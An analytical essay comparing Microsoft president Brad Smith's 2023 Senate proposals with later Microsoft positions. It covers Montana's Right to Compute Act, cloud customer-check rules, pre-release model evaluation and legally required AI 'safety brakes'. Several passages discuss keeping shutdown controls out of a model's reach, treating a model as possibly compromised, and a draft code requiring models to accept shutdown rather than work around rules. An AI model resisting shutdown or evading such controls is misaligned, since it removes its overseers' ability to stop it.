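In the United States, Montana came close to requiring a brake. Senate Bill 212 was introduced on 24 January 2025 and signed on 16 April, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025). The bill's main purpose was to limit the government's power to restrict private use of computers. But as first introduced, the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) also set three duties for anyone using AI to control critical infrastructure. The deployer had to be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control "within a reasonable amount of time". Before a full shutdown, it had to consider the disruption this might cause. It also had to have a fallback plan for running the facility without the AI, review the plan every year, and test it.

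This short text dealt with the grid problem better than Smith had, because a utility could not have met its requirements with an off switch alone.

None of the three duties became law. Daniel Zolnikov, the bill's sponsor, requested an amendment that replaced "shutdown capabilities" in the title with "a risk management policy". The version the Montana Legislature enacted requires deployers only to write a reasonable policy, taking into account NIST's AI Risk Management Framework or a similar standard. They write it after putting the system to use, with no deadline, and a plan prepared under federal requirements is enough. The Act therefore doesn't prevent a Montana utility from giving an AI control of its grid with no way to take that control back.

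Even the weaker duty may not cover the grid controller. It applies to AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", which the Act does not define. In other AI laws the phrase usually refers to decisions about people, such as loans and jobs, so Montana may have conflated the same two ideas that Smith and the senators did. The Act also excludes tools that answer questions or generate content in natural language, if they have a policy against unlawful content. Some companies might claim that exclusion for their AI agents.

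Montana's state and local authorities may now restrict private computing only where necessary for a "compelling government interest". The original bill listed the ability to shut down AI in critical infrastructure as one such interest, but the amendment also changed this list, which now mentions only the risk management policy. The list is not exhaustive, so a state agency could still try to require a safety brake, but it would have to make its own case for one.

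## Did Microsoft's later advocacy match the testimony?

Microsoft's later advocacy matched the testimony only in part. Smith kept asking for safety brakes, and by October 2026 he wanted them on more kinds of machine than in 2023. He also returned to the idea that governments should examine frontier models before release, though it is less clear whether he still wanted companies to need permission. He almost stopped mentioning the independent agency. When the federal government drafted a binding rule on customer checks, Microsoft asked it to require less.

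### Customer checks

On 29 January 2024, the Department of Commerce (2024) proposed a rule that resembled Smith's "know your customer" idea. The rule would require American cloud companies to tell the government when a foreign person rented their machines to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

According to Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, the rule would have required a company like Microsoft to collect its foreign customers' names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses, and to identify each account's real owner. When a foreign customer planned a large training run, the company would have had to report the expected computing power, the start and end dates, and the customer's security practices. The government could then have ordered it to close a dangerous customer's account. Microsoft had made a similar suggestion in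 May 2023, that data-centre operators might report very large uses of computing power.

Microsoft filed its comments on 29 April 2024. According to Friedman (2024), in *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers*, the company wanted the department to remove "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements" and to make cloud providers collect less from their customers. Microsoft was asking for a narrower rule, which was compatible with Smith's testimony. He had proposed identity checks at least for sensitive uses of highly capable models, while the department wanted them for foreign cloud customers in general, including those who had nothing to do with AI.

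Microsoft had been more hostile to the rule earlier. President Trump ordered a first version in January 2021 to stop hackers from renting American servers. Inside Cybersecurity's *Cloud service providers argue for ‘risk-based approach’ to prevent abuse* reports that Microsoft and Google Cloud asked the department that autumn to back away from the plan, arguing that their existing precautions already met the government's aims. Allison and Triolo write that the effort stalled amid industry pushback. So Microsoft opposed mandatory customer checks in 2021, recommended them in Smith's 2023 testimony, and asked for lighter ones in 2024.

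BSA, a trade association for software companies with Microsoft among its roughly 40 members, went into more detail in its filing (BSA, 2024). The filing is weaker evidence of Microsoft's views, because a member may disagree with parts of it. BSA accepted that customer checks "can play an important role" if the government aimed them at the most capable models, which is close to what Smith had told the Senate. It suggested that reporting start at 10^26 calculations, the threshold in President Biden's executive order on AI.

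BSA then asked the department to take out much of the rest. It wanted customers to be able to use their accounts before a provider had finished verifying their identity. Providers would keep records for at most 90 days after an account closed or fell out of use, instead of two years. They would not have to certify their checks every year or face criminal penalties. Smith had used banking as his model for customer checks, but American banks must keep customers' identity records for five years after an account closes.

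BSA also wanted cloud companies' customers to be responsible for reporting AI training. This request matters more than the others because it would defeat the purpose of involving cloud companies. Microsoft had wanted data centres licensed so that a regulator could enforce the model licence. If only developers had to report training, a dishonest one could leave it unreported.

The association did have practical reasons. A cloud company can see that a customer is using thousands of chips, but not necessarily what for, and it often lacks the information about models that the department wanted. BSA also thought that some of the reports would violate the Stored Communications Act, a federal privacy law, and that customers might move to foreign providers that ask fewer questions. It had made a broader objection in 2021, arguing that anyone skilled enough to launch attacks from American servers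 could also evade the customer checks (Inside Cybersecurity, 2021). If that is right, the objection applies equally to the checks Smith proposed in 2023.

The rule remained a proposal for at least a year. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* still listed it as proposed in March 2025.

### What Smith asked Congress for in 2025

Smith returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025 for a Commerce Committee hearing, chaired by Ted Cruz, on winning an "AI race" with China. In his written testimony, *Winning the AI Race* (Smith, 2025), he did not ask for a licence for AI models, an AI agency or safety brakes. He did ask the government to issue construction permits for the electricity grid faster.

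Most of his requests were for help. He asked for:

- investment in the grid, and training for the half a million new electricians he thought the country would need over ten years;
- more federal money for basic research, and public access to government data for training AI;
- AI education in schools and colleges, and more use of AI by government itself;
- export rules that would let American companies build data centres abroad quickly.

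In 2025, as in 2023, Smith described AI to senators as a stack of three layers, but this time he used the layers to show where to put support instead of rules. He also praised new White House guidance on how agencies buy AI, which stressed removing barriers to innovation, but he did not repeat his request that federal contractors attest to following NIST's risk standards.

Smith later supported a version of an idea about chip exports that he had floated at the 2023 hearing. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which set security standards for data centres abroad that used advanced American chips and capped the number of chips many countries could receive. Smith asked the Trump administration to drop the caps but backed the standards, which he said would keep chips from reaching China and safeguard advanced AI services.

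This was still a much smaller request than the data-centre licence. The export standards would protect the chips and the services running on them, but would not require developers of highly capable models to use approved data centres at home, or require operators to be able to shut down an AI system that was damaging a power grid. The caps, however, limited Microsoft's own plans, since it was building AI infrastructure in more than 40 countries.

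It would be unfair to read too much into the silence, since the committee had asked about competition and witnesses usually keep to the question. But less than two years earlier, Smith had called licensing "indispensable" in some high-risk scenarios. His 2025 testimony also covered the revival of high school shop classes, and he could easily have added a sentence on safety brakes to his pages on the electricity grid.

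### Approval before release

In September 2025, Blumenthal and Hawley gave Microsoft another chance to support requirements that developers must meet before deployment. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would ban companies from releasing advanced models unless they took part in a Department of Energy evaluation programme and supplied the information officials requested. This is weaker than the "license to deploy" that Smith had described to Senator Ossoff, because developers would have to submit their models for evaluation, but the models would not have to pass. It is unclear whether Microsoft supports the bill.

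Smith returned to the subject in July 2026, after the government had started to restrict models without any such law. In June, the Commerce Department, citing a cybersecurity risk, had used export-control law to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide. Weeks later, officials pressed OpenAI to limit the initial release of its GPT-5.6 models to partners the government had vetted. Both restrictions soon eased.

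In *Microsoft's Brad Smith on Washington's AI policy* (Nolan, 2026), Smith said, "What we really have right now is regulation without transparent or complete rules." He thought the government had been right to act on the risk from Fable, and that frontier models need to be assessed before release. But he complained that officials had only one tool, export controls, and that businesses cannot plan without rules. An executive order in June had set up a voluntary review of models before release but explicitly avoided a licensing system.

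A licensing law could have answered this complaint by setting published criteria for refusing or withdrawing a model and a clear process for Anthropic to appeal. Smith did not ask for such a law in the interview. He wanted the government to avoid being "heavy-handed" but to "have enough of a touch" to do what was necessary, which could mean almost anything. His 2023 outline was hardly more complete than the policy he was criticising.

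Smith was more specific in an October interview with the BBC. According to *Microsoft's Brad Smith says AI needs global safety rules, led by UK* (Constantin, 2026), he proposed a safety brake, a legal duty to report incidents, and a role for government evaluators before release. He called the last the biggest and most important. He also thought voluntary pledges were a good step but no longer enough, much as he had told the Senate in 2023 that self-regulation alone would not be enough.

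The reports differ on whether Smith wanted the evaluators to have a veto. Constantin's summary says Smith "wants" government sign-off, but the article itself asks whether evaluators should sign off frontier models. Reuters' *Microsoft president says milk faces more regulation than AI* (2026) reports that he called for independent evaluators "able to vet new developments", but a company might be free to ignore the result. Smith's examples suggest he leaned towards a veto. He compared AI to milk and passenger aircraft, and an airline cannot legally fly passengers in an aircraft that failed certification. He had used the same aircraft comparison in 2023 to explain the licence to deploy. The most likely reading is that he still favoured some form of compulsory approval but stopped short of committing Microsoft to it.

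Smith now looked to Britain to do the work. He said that its AI Security Institute had the strongest technical capability in the world for testing AI models, and that US officials view Britain differently from the European Union. That may make British leadership easier for the United States to accept. According to Reuters, the institute sees models before release under voluntary agreements with the companies. Unlike the agency Smith endorsed in 2023, it cannot refuse a licence to a model it finds dangerous. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has said that the government would consider regulating advanced models if this system proved insufficient.

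By October 2026, Smith had moved closer to the senators on incident reports, which their 2023 framework included. He wanted the law to require these reports, and to require companies to tell victims when an AI agent breaks into their systems, as companies already must after many data breaches. He does not seem to have asked for a public database like the one the senators proposed. A hospital would therefore learn that an agent had broken into its network, but other hospitals using the same agent might not hear about the break-in.

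### Safety brakes

Smith's request for a safety brake changed least. Windows Central's *Microsoft president compares artificial intelligence to Terminator* (2026) reports Smith calling for an emergency brake and for at least as much safety regulation as a carton of milk gets. He had already made the milk comparison in Euronews' *Microsoft President on how AI is going to change life* (2024). But in the Windows Central report he also warned about "onerous administration that would drive up costs", which he thought would hurt start-ups more than Microsoft.

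In 2024, California considered its own safety brake requirement. Senate Bill 1047 would have made developers build a shutdown control into models that took at least 10^26 calculations to train, according to THE Journal's *Anthropic Offers Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024). The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development, objected that the bill did not explain how this would work for open models, which other people can copy and run. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. Smith's testimony did not automatically commit Microsoft to supporting it, because the bill selected models by the size of their training run rather than by what they controlled, which was Smith's criterion. The bill was still a rare chance to back a legal duty to build an off switch, but no public statement by Microsoft for or against it is easy to find.

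In October 2026, Smith wanted a safety brake on any AI system that controls critical infrastructure or autonomous devices. Autonomous devices could include delivery robots and self-driving cars, few of which would have met his 2023 test of a risk of large-scale harm. He wanted a brake both at the company running the model and in the cloud infrastructure, the same two levels of protection as in his written testimony. The reports do not mention periodic testing or a plan for running a power grid after the brake cuts off the AI system controlling it.

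Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, made a related argument that month. Sunil (2026), in *Microsoft’s Brad Smith calls for global AI safety rules*, quotes his view that companies "must assume a model is compromised and contain it from the start". Nadella also said that an authorised person should always be able to stop a model in the middle of a task, and that the controls should be separate from the model. Separating the controls improves on Smith's 2023 proposal because it keeps the brake out of the model's reach. But Nadella was calling for stronger industry standards, while Smith was calling for law, and a company in a hurry can leave out a feature that only an industry standard requires.

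### What Microsoft adopted for itself

In its Frontier Governance Framework of February 2025, Microsoft also committed to testing its most capable models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with weapons or cyberattacks, and to holding back a model if it could not reduce the risk enough. Smith had suggested that a licensing regulator might require steps like these. Under the framework, however, Microsoft itself designs the tests, judges the results and decides what to do if a model fails.

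In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft requires models to accept being shut down and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned for a revised version to guide its development work from 2027.

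The code would work through training, which can make a model more likely to stop when told to, but the brake has to work even if the model does not stop or has misunderstood its instructions. Microsoft would need both, and neither document binds its competitors.

### Convenience or adaptation?

A cynic would say that Microsoft supports regulation when it is vague or falls on somebody else. The best evidence is the customer-identification rule, a detailed proposal that would have cost cloud companies money. Microsoft asked for a lighter version. The 2025 testimony also fits, as nearly everything Smith requested would have helped Microsoft build data centres or sell AI. Even his complaint in July 2026 had a commercial side. He told Nolan that foreign customers will not buy American technology unless they are confident of "continuity of supply", and sudden government bans on models damage that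 confidence.

The kinder explanation is that Smith asked for what he thought governments might do, since lawmakers soon stop listening to a lobbyist who keeps asking for something impossible. In September 2023, two senators were proposing a licensing regime, and he endorsed it. By May 2025, Congress had lost interest, and he was speaking to a committee whose chairman had objected even to AI bills with industry support. After the government began restricting models in 2026, he started talking again about assessing models before release.

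Smith's silence in 2025 doesn't help decide between these explanations, because we would expect it under either one. The 2024 filing is more useful because the Biden administration wanted customer checks and could impose them without a new law, so Microsoft was not adapting to a Congress that was unlikely to pass one. This supports the cynical explanation, but only slightly, since a company can sincerely support a rule and still object to its paperwork.

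The October interview fits poorly with the cynical explanation, because brakes in cloud infrastructure would cost Microsoft money, and approval before release would cover its own frontier models as well as OpenAI's. It also fits poorly with the kinder explanation, because President Trump was calling on AI companies to regulate themselves. At a summit he hosted, technology leaders had just signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which Sunil describes as voluntary and without penalties. Smith still asked for binding rules, but he did so in a BBC interview and suggested that Britain should lead. That commits Microsoft to much less than supporting a particular bill in Congress would.

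| Request in 2023 | Later position | Whose position | Did it match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model licence | Not in the 2025 testimony; assessment before release in 2026, perhaps with a veto | Smith, in testimony and press interviews | Partly |
| Independent agency | Not in the 2025 testimony; praise in 2026 for a British institute that cannot refuse a model | Smith, in testimony and press interviews | Barely |
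| Data-centre licence | Security standards for data centres abroad, without caps on chips (2025) | Smith, in testimony | In a narrower form |
| Customer checks | Targeted checks, with less data collection (2024) | Microsoft, in a filing | In a weaker form |
| | Checks on the most capable models, with customers reporting their own training runs (2024) | BSA, not Microsoft itself | In a much weaker form |
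| Safety brakes | Not in the 2025 testimony; a legal duty covering infrastructure and autonomous devices (2026) | Smith, in testimony and press interviews | Yes, apart from 2025 |
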